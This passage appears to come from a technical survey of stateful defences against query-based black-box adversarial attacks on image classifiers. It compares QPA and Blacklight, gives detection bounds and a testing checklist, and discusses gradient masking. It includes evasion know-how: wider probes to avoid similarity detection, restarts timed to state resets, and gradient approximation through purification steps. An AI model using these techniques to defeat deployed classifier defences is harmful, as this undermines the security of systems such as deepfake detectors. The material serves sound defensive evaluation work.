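*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defence should judge queries in groups. Its system, QPA, links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. An attack gradually builds a large connected group, while most ordinary queries remain unlinked. QPA adds up the similarities in each group, uses a statistical test to pick out unusually high totals, and passes groups of more than 15 queries to a small neural network for a final decision.

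The next table shows the share of queries that each defence flagged on ImageNet, and the average number of queries before the first detection.

| Attack | Blacklight: flagged | Queries to detect | QPA: flagged | Queries to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98% | 2.1 | 99% | 17.7 |
| Square Attack | 98% | 2.0 | 99% | 17.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 6.2 | 98% | 17.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 9.4 | 99% | 18.6 |
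| SurFree | 5% | 7.7 | 99% | 18.4 |

Blacklight's 3% for the Boundary Attack is far below the 95% in its original ImageNet test. The original test used targeted attacks instead of the untargeted ones used here, so Blacklight's performance may depend heavily on where an attack starts.

Across four datasets, QPA flagged an average of 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of ordinary ones. Blacklight averaged 71% and 0.77%, but most of its false alarms came from a single test on MNIST.

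Blacklight and QPA differed more when ordinary users sent similar images. On frames from YouTube videos, Blacklight's false-alarm rate was 31.7% and QPA's was 0.23%. Blacklight would therefore be impractical for a deepfake detector that checks videos frame by frame, because it would refuse almost a third of the frames.

QPA's weakness is its delay of about 18 queries, because half of the attacks in the original Square Attack tests on ResNet-50 succeeded within 11 queries.

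### Accuracy against concealment

An attacker could make queries less similar by probing further away. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues studied how this affects the attacker and the defender in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). In their simplest model, the defense rounds each of d pixel values to a bin and flags a probe only if every value lands in the same bin as in an earlier query. Let β be the standard deviation of the probe's change to each value, measured in bin widths, and let F be the false-alarm rate.

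The printed theorem uses the chance that all d values leave their bins, although one is enough to avoid a match. With that corrected, the bound is

$$\text{detection rate}\ \le\ 1-(1-F)\left[1-\left(2\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)-1\right)^d\right]$$

For d = 3,072, this allows a detection rate of up to 99.8% when β is 0.1 but no more than F when β is 0.2. Blacklight tolerates many changed values, so its detection rate doesn't fall as abruptly.

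A more general theorem covers defences that flag any query within a chosen distance of an earlier one. It also links detection to false alarms, but the bound stays close to 100% unless the probes are about as far from the image as unrelated photographs are from each other, which is much farther than real attacks probe.

Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints of Blacklight and of PIHA, a similar defence, on two collections of a million images. For a given false-alarm rate, both defences detected fewer probes as the radius grew, but the wider probes also produced directions that raised the classifier's loss less. The attacker therefore has to give up some accuracy to avoid detection, though perhaps not at every radius. In Hayes's tests, two-sided estimates used slightly fewer queries at a radius of 0.01 than at 0.001.

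Defenders can also catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. When Li, Shan and colleagues allowed attackers a perturbation budget of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, three times the usual one, Blacklight detected 75% of Boundary Attack runs. Lowering the detection threshold from 25 shared codes to 15 raised this to 100%, but also raised the false alarm rate from almost zero to 0.74%.

### Testing a stateful defence

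Adaptive attacks, which testers design with a particular defence in mind, have since weakened several stateful defences, including QPA. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, therefore recommend that testers:

- measure how often the defence flags ordinary queries
- attack it under an ℓ∞ budget as well as an ℓ2 budget
- repeat the attack with new random starting points
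- use several realistic perturbation budgets
- include an adaptive attack designed for that defence.

AdvQDet, which compares images using the output of a neural network, shows why false alarms matter. It detects most attacks within three queries, but at one similarity threshold it flagged 91% of ordinary images of 30 km/h speed-limit signs, and at a stricter one it still flagged 32%.

The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of norm. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded against QPA on 1% of ImageNet images under an ℓ2 budget and on 32.5% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. In the ℓ∞ test, QPA flagged 98% of the queries. Many of the successes probably came in the first few queries, before QPA had enough evidence to flag them. Four restarts raised the success rate to 41.5%. Restarts are a realistic threat because stateful defences must clear their stored queries periodically, typically once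 a day.

Combining defences can help. When Ali and colleagues added random cropping to AdvQDet, their adaptive attack's success rate after 21 restarts fell from 75.5% to 49.0% at a large budget of 0.09.

### When a failed attack is a warning

An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack can't find a useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that supposedly resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on hiding or breaking the gradient, which is known as gradient masking. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

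Some of these were purification defences, which try to clean an image, for example by removing noise, before the model classifies it. The cleaning step may have no usable gradient, so an ordinary gradient-based attack fails even though the classifier is as weak as before. A tester can get around this by running the cleaning step normally but calculating the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. With methods of this kind, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such defence on ImageNet to 0%. Purification could also hinder score-based attacks by removing the small changes they use to probe the model, which would have much the same effect as rounding the scores.

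If a black-box attack beats a gradient-based one, the defense is probably hiding the model's gradients, because an attacker with full access to the model can do everything a black-box attacker can. Athalye and colleagues give other signs of hidden gradients: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or a larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

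A badly chosen step size can produce some of the signs of gradient masking on a model that has none. Suppose a tester runs PGD from the original image for 20 steps of 0.1 pixel levels. No pixel value can change by more than 2 levels, so raising the budget from 2 levels to 8 makes no difference, and a weak model looks robust. Steps that are too long can also weaken an iterative attack.

The tester should vary the step size and the number of iterations separately until the gradient-based attack stops improving, and then compare it with the black-box attack. If the black-box attack still does better, masked gradients are a more likely explanation than poor tuning.
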